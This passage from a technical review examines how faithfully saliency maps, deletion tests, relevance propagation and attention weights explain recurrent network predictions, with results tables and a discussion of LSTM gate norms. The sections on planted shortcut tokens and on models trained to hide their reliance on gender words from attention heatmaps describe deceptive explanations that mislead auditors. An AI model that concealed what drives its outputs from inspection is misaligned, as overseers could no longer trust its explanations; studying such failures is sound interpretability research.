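| Saliency | 61 | 67 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 63 |
| Deleting one word | 79 | 85 | 78 | 54 | 81 | 79 |
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |

Choosing a word at random scores about 70% on Yelp, so the newsgroups are the harder test. In the agreement test, choosing the last word before the verb scores 66%, better than saliency in both networks.

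The second row shows the later of Murdoch and Szlam's two word scores, the closest thing to an accumulated weight that anyone has tested in this way. It does about as well as relevance propagation in the LSTM but worse in the GRU, perhaps because GRUs often reorganise their memory abruptly. Poerner and colleagues advise against the method because it follows only what the network carries forward by addition. Its success in the LSTM does not carry over to gate norms, which leave out the content and the classifier's weights that this score includes.

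They also tested quasi-recurrent networks, which compute their gates and contents from a window of five words instead of from the hidden state. In these networks, the same score picked a word from the right newsgroup fragment about 80% of the time. But it picked a word that people had marked as relevant only 36% of the time in one network and 51% in the other. The score probably often lands on the wrong word within the window, which still counts as a hit in the hybrid test if that word is in the right fragment.

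The agreement test assumes that the network uses the subject, which is reasonable when the network is accurate. But other words can also be good clues to the plural, such as "few" in "few if any events in history are". *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, a 2020 paper, used relevance propagation to show that LSTMs that better distinguish subjects from other nouns are also better at agreement. It is therefore less certain that a weak network relies on the subject.

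When the model predicted the wrong grammatical number, Poerner and colleagues checked whether each method ranked a noun with that number highest. For the LSTM, Murdoch and Szlam's score did so 57% of the time, compared with 92% when the prediction was right. Choosing at random succeeds 12% of the time for wrong predictions and 33% for right ones. So even a good method often fails to identify a noun that could explain a mistake.

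### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, combined ordinary text with a known answer. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real film reviews and online comments, set the labels of these copies by a rule, and added them to the original training data. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. They used three rules:

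- A single token gives the label.
- A token gives the label only if a second token is also present.
- The order of two tokens gives the label.

They then checked that the networks had learned the rule. BiLSTMs trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.8% on new texts labelled by the rule, while those trained only on the original data scored 50%. A network that applies the rule this reliably must be relying on the planted tokens. For the two-token rules, they also added just one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that this token alone did not reveal the label.

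The measure is the percentage of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, looking at one token for the single-token rule and two for the others. For the BiLSTM it was:

| Method | Short reviews, one token | Short reviews, token in context | Short reviews, ordered pair | Long reviews, one token | Long reviews, token in context | Long reviews, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
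| Integrated gradients | 100 | 72 | 83 | 99 | 67 | 80 |
| LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 66 | 80 |
| Saliency | 95 | 50 | 51 | 100 | 50 | 52 |

Integrated gradients averages the derivatives at points between an empty input and the real one. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on copies of the text with random words masked.

All four methods score very well with one token and worse with two. Saliency gets about 50% with two, the score of a method that finds one token of each pair and misses the other. Yet in BERT, saliency found 99% or more of the tokens in short reviews under every rule, while gradient times input found between 29% and 58%. A good result in one architecture is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in another. These figures come from one training run for each model, and Bastings and colleagues did not test gate values or relevance propagation.

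### Networks built by hand

Even when we know what rule a network follows, we may not know how it does so. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed this uncertainty by choosing all the weights himself. One of his networks decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its single unit has every gate fixed near 1 and adds a positive value at each "a" and a negative value of equal size at each "b". The gate activations are therefore the same at every symbol. This correctly reflects that all symbols are equally important, but it cannot show that the two letters push the output in opposite directions.

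For another task, Hao built two networks that detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. The networks give the same answers but compute them differently. One counts letters and pairs in its cell state. The other simulates a finite-state machine, and its forget gates clear the cell at every step, so everything it remembers passes through the hidden state.

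In this second network, the accumulated weight of every symbol except the last is practically zero, because each of these weights includes at least one closed forget gate. For the string "acb", the weight on "a" is negligible even though the answer depends on it. The forget-gate version of the gate reading also fails, since $1 - f_t$ is close to 1 at every symbol. Hand-built networks may differ from trained ones, but this one shows that an LSTM can solve a task perfectly even when the accumulated weight of a decisive input is close to zero.

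Relevance propagation failed here too, although Hao used the version that gives gates no relevance. Like saliency and gradient times input, it gave relevance only to the last symbol. In the network that compares a's and b's, it often gave zero relevance to the start of a string where the two letters cancelled out. This happened in 0.2% of test strings when the gates were at 0.982, but in 99.8% when they were within 0.00001 of 1. So the rule that did best at subtraction can fail in a network with saturated gates.

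### The objection to deletion tests

A text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word is gone. Poerner and colleagues raised this objection because deletion breaks the syntax. In their agreement test, replacing one word at a time with a blank found the subject more often than deleting the word did (91% against 81% in the GRU, and 86% against 79% in the LSTM).

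Replacing a letter with a blank can also be misleading. In Hao's state-machine network, a blank resets the hidden state to its starting value, so the network behaves as if the string began at the next symbol. The change in the output therefore measures the effect of erasing everything up to that point, not just one letter.

Redundancy causes a different kind of error, and deleting several words at once to correct it can make the text stranger. For the LSTM on newsgroups, deleting one word at a time gave 54% hits and deleting seven neighbouring words at a time gave 77%, presumably because several words in a passage indicate the same topic. In the agreement test, the longer deletions lowered the LSTM's result from 79% to 66%.

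Arras and colleagues compared their deletions with random deletions of the same number of words, which cancels out the damage that any deletion would cause. They got similar results when they set word embeddings to zero instead of deleting the words. The comparison is only a partial control, because some deletions break a sentence more than others. A method that happened to favour main verbs might beat random deletion for that reason alone.

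Hao's letter-pair task avoids the objection because a string with a letter removed is still a valid string. He deleted symbols in order of rank, highest first, until no pair was left, and recorded the percentage of the string deleted. In the counting network, the figure was 64.3% for relevance propagation, compared with 96.1% for random deletion and 42.7% for the best possible order. In the state-machine network, relevance propagation did no better than random, at 96.0%, and unnatural inputs cannot be the cause.

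For natural language, the closest equivalent is to replace a word with another that fits, as in the matched sentences where only the subject's number changes. Researchers can also retrain the network on masked texts, but then they are testing a different network.

### Randomisation checks

Some tests can be run without knowing which inputs are decisive. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, starting at the output layer and working down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. If an explanation stays the same after such a change, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed when they randomised the weights, and resembled the output of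 an edge detector.

Later work weakened the case for using the check to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, so the method is not at fault if the trained and untrained networks give similar maps. When they trained a network to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the two networks.

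*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that pure noise does extremely well on the randomisation check, because two random maps have nothing in common. Also, a faithful explanation should change only partly when just the upper layers become random, because features that the lower layers ignore should stay irrelevant. In tests that blurred parts of the image, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, although they do worse on the randomisation check. The check is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

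Results for images may not hold for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that integrated gradients kept the outline of an image after randomisation but changed completely in BERT. In text, each token's score is a sum over the entries of its embedding, and positive and negative entries tend to cancel.

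Gate norms would fail the first step of the check. An LSTM classifier computes its gates before its output layer, so randomising only that layer leaves every gate norm unchanged. The tokens that drive the output can change a great deal, because the new weights may ignore units that mattered before. Binder and colleagues' argument justifies some similarity, but not a ranking that is the same for every possible output layer.

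Randomizing the gate weights does change the gate norms, but they may still follow a pattern unrelated to training. When the weights are random, an embedding with a larger norm produces a wider spread in the sums passed to the gates. This spreads out the gate values, which raises the gate norm even if their average stays at 0.5. If the sums have a standard deviation of 0.5 at one word and 2 at another, the second word's gate norm is about 15% larger. A heatmap of gate norms therefore needs an untrained network as a control.

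### The missing test of gate norms

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have evaluated raw gate norms with a deletion test or a test whose decisive inputs are known. Wang and Jiang's averages by word class do not qualify, because they rely on the assumption that content words matter more than stop words. Fan and colleagues come closest. They know which two tokens decide the label and recorded the gates at each kind of token, but they did not rank the tokens of each sequence by gate norm or count how often the decisive ones ranked highest.

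The planted shortcuts would make a good test, and Bastings and colleagues have published their models and data. A researcher could check how often the planted token has the largest input-gate norm in the text. A high rate would not be enough to show that the model relies on the token, because an invented token may have an unusual embedding that opens the gates wherever it appears. The token-in-context rule provides a control, because the same token decides the label only when its partner is present. If the gate norm at the token is higher when the partner comes before it than when the partner is absent, the gate is responding to more than the token itself.

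## Whether attention weights over recurrent states explain predictions

Of the quantities that researchers have tested at length, attention weights are the most similar to gate values. The tests often use models with an attention layer on top of a BiLSTM. Both attention weights and gate values are numbers that the model computes at each token and uses to scale a vector, and people take a large value of either as a sign that the word matters.

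### What the weights multiply

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the standard model. A BiLSTM turns the words into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The model then pools them by learned attention, with a small network computing each state's score $e_t$:

$$
e_t = u\cdot\tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp e_t}{\sum_k \exp e_k}, \qquad \bar h = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t .
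$$

The vector $u$ and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. The query $q$ represents a second text, such as a question about the first, and drops out when there is only one text. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and constant $b$ then computes the output score from $\bar h$. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite that score for a two-class task as

$$
s = \theta\cdot\bar h + b = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, p_t, \qquad p_t = \theta\cdot h_t + b .
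$$

Here $p_t$ is the score the classifier would give if all the attention were on state $t$. It can be positive or negative, and the attention weight alone contains no information about it.

### Agreement with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the derivative of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in the output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. They also tested a simpler encoder that computes each word's vector without using the neighbouring words.

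| Texts | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leaving the word out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film review sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Negative full-length film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes of patients with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

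Agreement is weak for the BiLSTM and much stronger for the encoder without context. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports the same pattern. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM weakens agreement because any word in the text can influence any hidden state.

They concede two weaknesses. Gradients and deletion may not be faithful themselves, so disagreement with them does not prove that attention is wrong. And $\tau$ counts every pair of words equally, including hundreds of pairs in a long text where neither word matters. The second weakness seems serious. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used the ordinary Pearson correlation, which large values dominate. For its LSTM, attention and gradients correlated at 0.71 on film review sentences and 0.80 on full-length reviews, but only 0.19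 on pairs of questions that might be paraphrases. In sentiment classification, attention and gradients may therefore agree fairly well about the top few words, even where their full rankings differ.

### Changing the weights after training

Jain and Wallace also tested whether the output depends on how the attention weights are assigned to words. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, this change was small even when one word originally had a very large weight.

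Jain and Wallace then searched for substitute weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In one negative review, the model's own weights favoured "waste" and the substitutes favoured "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. They conclude that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading. The main exception was hospital notes that indicated diabetes, where changing the weights changed the output considerably, probably because a few words signal the diagnosis very reliably.

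Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Their recurrent encoders are bidirectional GRUs, and some of their models attend to sentences instead of words. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, which is easier than correctly ranking the words.

Removing the state with the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random state. But in the recurrent models that attend to sentences, removing that state left the predicted label unchanged in at least 84% of texts, even though these models typically assign weights to ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal its topic.

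Serrano and Smith then removed states one after another until the label changed, ranking them either by attention weight or by the derivative of the model's decision with respect to each weight. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the derivative ranking changed the label sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. For the two-class score above, the derivative with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $p_t$, the factor that attention weights omit. Ranking by the derivative times the weight, which gives the full term $\alpha_t p_t$, often worked slightly better than ranking by the derivative alone.

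This comparison somewhat disadvantages attention rankings. The derivative has a sign, so ranking by it places the states that support the current label first. Removing states in order of attention also removes some that oppose the label, which makes the label harder to change. Still, people who use attention heatmaps to explain a label rarely allow for this, so the test reflects how they use the heatmaps.

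Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object to the substitute weights. A trained layer computes the real weights from the hidden states, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for substitutes separately for each text and imposed them from outside, so the model might never produce them. The search also has a lot of freedom. For an average film review in their data, which has 179 tokens, 177 weights can vary freely while the sum of the weights and the output stay fixed, provided that no weight becomes negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false, because attention may provide one of several explanations.

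The objection works against treating the substitute weights as rival accounts of what the model did, but it is weaker against the shuffling test. If the output stays the same wherever the largest weight is moved, the output does not depend on that weight's position, even if the model would never have put it elsewhere.

### Training models with other weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter preferred to change the weights through training. They first trained BiLSTMs whose attention weights were fixed and uniform. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than one point. They excluded both datasets, arguing that attention cannot be an explanation in a model that does not need it.

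They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from run to run. The weights were surprisingly stable on film review sentences. They varied a great deal on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so finding very different substitute weights for those notes is less remarkable.

Next, they gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If these weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. Finally, they trained "adversarial" BiLSTMs to imitate the original model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original's, and gave those weights to the simple network as well. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

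| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full-length film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 77.5 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 90.2 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 70.6 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| Separate words, uniform weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Separate words, weights from the BiLSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
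| Separate words, weights from the adversarial BiLSTM | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The BiLSTM's weights guide the simple network better than the weights it learns on its own, which is good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights usually guide it poorly. Yet the adversarial BiLSTM that produced the last figure for full-length reviews itself scored 90.5, with attention that diverged from the original by 0.615 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, though less easy than the text-by-text search suggested.

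They conclude from the adversarial weights' failure as guides that those weights are worse explanations. Another interpretation fits the numbers at least as well. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models with the same adversarial objective and found that the attention usually collapsed onto one uninformative word. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at that word can contain a summary of the whole text, so the classifier still works. The simple network receives only the word itself and fails. The guide test therefore measures whether the weights point to useful words, and a model can process a text well even when they do not.

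Pruthi and colleagues went further and trained models to give almost no attention to chosen words that the task required. They knew how much these words mattered because they had also trained models on texts without them. For the BiLSTM, the results were:

| Task and chosen words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention on the words | Trained to hide: accuracy | Trained to hide: attention on the words |
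|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon (gender words) | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3% | 96.7 | under 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject (pronouns) | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8% | 100 | under 0.000001% |
| Sentiment (the review, beside an unrelated sentence) | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7% | 61.0 | 0.07% |
| Graduate admission (ranks and percentiles) | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9% | 74.2 | under 0.01% |

In the first two tasks, the models still relied on words that received almost no attention. In the sentiment task, accuracy fell well below the original. In the admissions task, it fell to the level of a model that never saw the ranks, so the admissions model may have stopped using them.

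Three people looked at attention heatmaps for the occupation models. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of predictions under ordinary attention and none under the manipulated attention, although both models used gender.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, reply that a model trained with a different objective is no longer the standard model, so its behaviour does not measure how faithful standard attention is. That is fair, but the manipulated models do show that a near-zero weight does not guarantee a near-zero effect, and an auditor who sees only the heatmap cannot tell which kind of model produced it.

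### Mixing and similar states

A hidden state also carries information from other words, so the attention weight on it is not a weight on the word at that position alone. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated this with the biographies. They trained the BiLSTM to hide its use of pronouns, then set the attention on the pronouns to zero. The model still classified over 99% of the texts correctly, because the recurrent connections had passed the pronoun information to neighbouring states. Accuracy fell to about 50% in a model with no recurrence, which applied attention directly to the word embeddings.

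Serrano and Smith found the same effect in ordinary models by varying how much context the encoder uses. With a recurrent encoder over words, they had to remove a large share of the states before the label changed. The share was much smaller with an encoder that covers only a few neighbouring words, and smaller still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the states about as well as the derivatives did, or better.

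Mixing makes the states resemble one another, and this limits what the weights can do. If $\alpha'$ is any other set of weights that also sums to one, the score changes by at most

$$
\Big|\sum_t (\alpha'_t - \alpha_t)\,p_t\Big| \;\le\; \big(\max_t p_t - \min_t p_t\big)\cdot \tfrac12\sum_t|\alpha'_t-\alpha_t| ,
$$

and the last factor is never more than 1. Suppose every state in a positive review has a $p_t$ between 2.0 and 2.4. Then any weights whatever give a probability between 0.88 and 0.92, and shuffling them can hardly matter.

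Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states in a text are by averaging the cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. This average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for LSTMs across their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. The measure is indirect because states can differ greatly in directions that the classifier ignores. Tutek and Šnajder measured the differences that affect the classifier by giving it one hidden state at a time. On business and world news, a single state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887, so nearly any word's state was enough to classify the article.

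Recurrent states mix information from several tokens, which may also explain why attention often falls on unexpected tokens. In Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTM for Yelp reviews, 28.6% of the attention went to punctuation, which makes up 11.0% of the tokens. If the state at a full stop summarises the sentence, a heatmap that highlights full stops may correctly indicate which states the classifier used, even though it is implausible as an explanation.

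### Keeping states close to their words

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to make the states more distinct. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM whose training penalises the average cosine, which fell to between 0.04 and 0.24. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the outputs much more. In the Diversity LSTM for Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell to 3.1%.

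They also trained a separate component to select a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. On full-length film reviews, these words received 47% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 76% of the Diversity LSTM's, even though the Diversity LSTM's selections were shorter. This is better evidence than the shuffling because it concerns words rather than recurrent states.

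The change in the Diversity LSTM may reduce how much the network uses context. On film review sentences, it scored 79.95%, close to the 80.05% of a network that processes words separately and below the ordinary LSTM's 81.79%. On Yelp, however, the Diversity LSTM still outscored the network that processes words separately (95.40% against 92.85%).

Tutek and Šnajder attribute the problem to the training task, which does not require a classifier to preserve the identity of each word. They tried penalising the distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding ("tying"), and training the network to predict masked words alongside the main task. The table shows F1 and the points lost when they shuffled the attention weights.

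| Dataset | Ordinary F1 | Loss | Tying F1 | Loss | Masked words F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| Full-length film reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| News articles | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

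The ordinary models lose more than one might expect from Jain and Wallace's account, especially on long texts. Both remedies make the output depend more on the weights while barely reducing accuracy. A larger loss doesn't prove that the largest weights were on the right words. Tutek and Šnajder define the right words by human judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call a test of plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder also say that their remedies are by no means foolproof.

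In preliminary experiments with deeper networks, shuffling mattered less. An ordinary three-layer LSTM lost at most 1.4 points on the four datasets tested, presumably because each additional layer mixes the words again.

### Correcting weights for vector size

Kobayashi and colleagues corrected attention weights in Transformers by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales. In the BiLSTM classifier, the same correction gives $\alpha_t\lVert h_t\rVert$. If two states have weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and lengths of 1 and 3, the corrected values are 0.3 and 0.6, so the second state ranks above the first.

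Pruthi and colleagues provide a clear case where the correction is needed. Their model without recurrence could not pass information between words, so training lengthened the embeddings of the pronouns, which offset their low attention weights. This did not happen in the BiLSTM, where recurrence already passed information between words.

For a linear classifier, the norm is only a rough correction, because a long hidden state perpendicular to $\theta$ adds nothing to the score, and two long states can push the score in opposite directions. The signed term $\alpha_t\,\theta\cdot h_t$ accounts for both cases. A norm makes more sense inside a Transformer, where many later layers use the result and there is no single $\theta$. Both corrections measure the contribution of a hidden state, which mixes information from several words, so neither isolates the contribution of the word at that position.

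### Masking words and retraining

Madsen and colleagues tested rankings of words instead of recurrent states. They started from an earlier test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter masks the words that a ranking method places highest, retrains the model on the masked texts and measures how far performance falls. Retraining lets the model get used to the masks, which answers the objection that performance falls only because masked text confuses the model. If performance falls further than it does with random masking, the ranking method has found words that matter.

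Redundancy can hide a good ranking. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", and the retrained model may do just as well. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask 10% of the words, retrain, compute a new ranking with the retrained model and repeat. Once "great" has gone, a faithful method should pick out "liked". They summarise the result as

$$
\frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with every word masked}} ,
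$$

where the curves plot performance against the share of words masked. Zero means no better than random. For the BiLSTM with attention, averaged over five runs, the percentages were:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Full-length film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
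| Film review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Stories, one supporting fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| Stories, two supporting facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| Stories, three supporting facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention beats random masking on every dataset, though only barely for anaemia, and is among the best methods on all but the film review sentences. The best method varies with both the task and the model. For example, integrated gradients scored −13.9 on SNLI with the BiLSTM and 56.7 with RoBERTa, a Transformer.

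Both these results and those of the shuffling experiments can be true. Shuffling leaves the hidden states unchanged, and many of them may already contain information about an important word. Masking removes the word before the BiLSTM can spread that information. A word with a large attention weight can therefore be essential to the prediction even if the prediction doesn't depend on where that weight is placed.

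Madsen and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the method. Because it retrains the model at every step, it evaluates attention in an architecture rather than in one particular trained network. A ranking can score well by finding words that are informative about the label, whether or not the original network used them. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the retraining by training a single model on masked texts beforehand, so that the masked inputs in the test resemble its training data.

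### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Work on this question now mostly concerns Transformers and applications, and both views of attention are still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) follows Wiegreffe and Pinter in treating attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation. It also tests the weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and checking how the predictions change.

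*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) is more sceptical. It examines language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. When the pressure to use the word was high, average attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both, so attention did not distinguish the two outcomes. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal that does not directly indicate what information the model uses.

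*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist. One reason is that attention takes no extra computation and, in Madsen and colleagues' results, sometimes ranks words better. Those results also show why this has to be checked for each model and task.

### Which results carry over to gates

Gate activations also mix information across words, because the gates at each word depend on the previous hidden state. In a single-layer forward LSTM, the only other words that can influence the gates are earlier ones, whereas a BiLSTM state under an attention layer can reflect the whole text. Gates in upper layers, or in a layer above a BiLSTM, have the same problem as attention.

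Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM could still use a pronoun that received zero attention, because the recurrence had already spread the pronoun's information to other states before the attention layer. Gates, by contrast, act inside the recurrence. A word can affect later steps of its layer only by writing through the input gate, erasing through the forget gate or changing the output gate. If it did none of these in any unit, it would have no effect on those steps. Real gates never close that completely, but a near-zero attention weight doesn't rule out a word's influence even in principle.

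Gate values also ignore vector size, as attention weights do. Kobayashi and colleagues corrected for this in attention, and the equivalent for an LSTM is to measure the length of $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, the amount a token writes to memory. The parallel with attention is again limited. Pruthi and colleagues' model without recurrence could lengthen an embedding as much as it needed to, but the values in $\tilde{c}_t$ are bounded, so a nearly closed input gate stores almost nothing. Later weights could still amplify that small amount, so it may be possible to train an LSTM to hide its use of a word from a plot of input gates, but these experiments do not establish that.

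Attention weights and gate norms are never negative and don't refer to a class, so the same values would explain a positive and a negative label equally well. Serrano and Smith found that derivatives usually identify the decisive states sooner than attention weights do. They did not test gates, but this shared limitation is a good reason to expect the same result for them.

The argument from similar states does not carry over to gates, because gates need not sum to one. Attention weights cannot affect the average of identical hidden states, but gates can affect the cell state even when all the contents are identical. If every content in the earlier three-token example is 0.2, the accumulated weights of 0.405, 0.27 and 0.6 give a cell state of 0.255. Exchanging the input gates of the first two tokens changes the weights to 0.135, 0.81 and 0.6, and the cell state to 0.309. The exchange changes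 the total weight, which shuffling attention weights cannot do. For the same reason, Serrano and Smith's method of rescaling the remaining weights after a removal has no natural equivalent for gates.

Jain and Wallace's test with substitute weights does not carry over to gates either. They could change the attention weights and keep every hidden state fixed because the attention layer comes after the BiLSTM. Changing an input gate, however, changes the cell state, the hidden state and every later gate and content vector. An experimenter could record all the other values and hold them constant, but the result would describe a copy of the network with those values frozen. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detaching weights from the model that computes them would apply even more strongly. Gate-weighted pooling is an exception because the norms also serve as weights after the recurrence, so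 they can be shuffled like attention weights.

An attention weight in these models is one number per word, as a gate norm is, so the failures of attention weights as explanations are stronger evidence against gate norms than against readings of single units. These experiments did not test the two units that Lakretz and colleagues found to carry grammatical number.

Of the findings on attention, the favourable ones apply least to gates. Training adjusts an attention layer only to weight the states just before the classifier uses them, whereas gates also have to control what the network keeps and clears at every step. Madsen and colleagues' good scores for attention are therefore no reason to expect good scores for gate norms. Their test would still work for gate norms, since it needs only a ranking of the words. The diabetes notes and the short stories would be sensible places to start, because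 attention weights did find the important words there.
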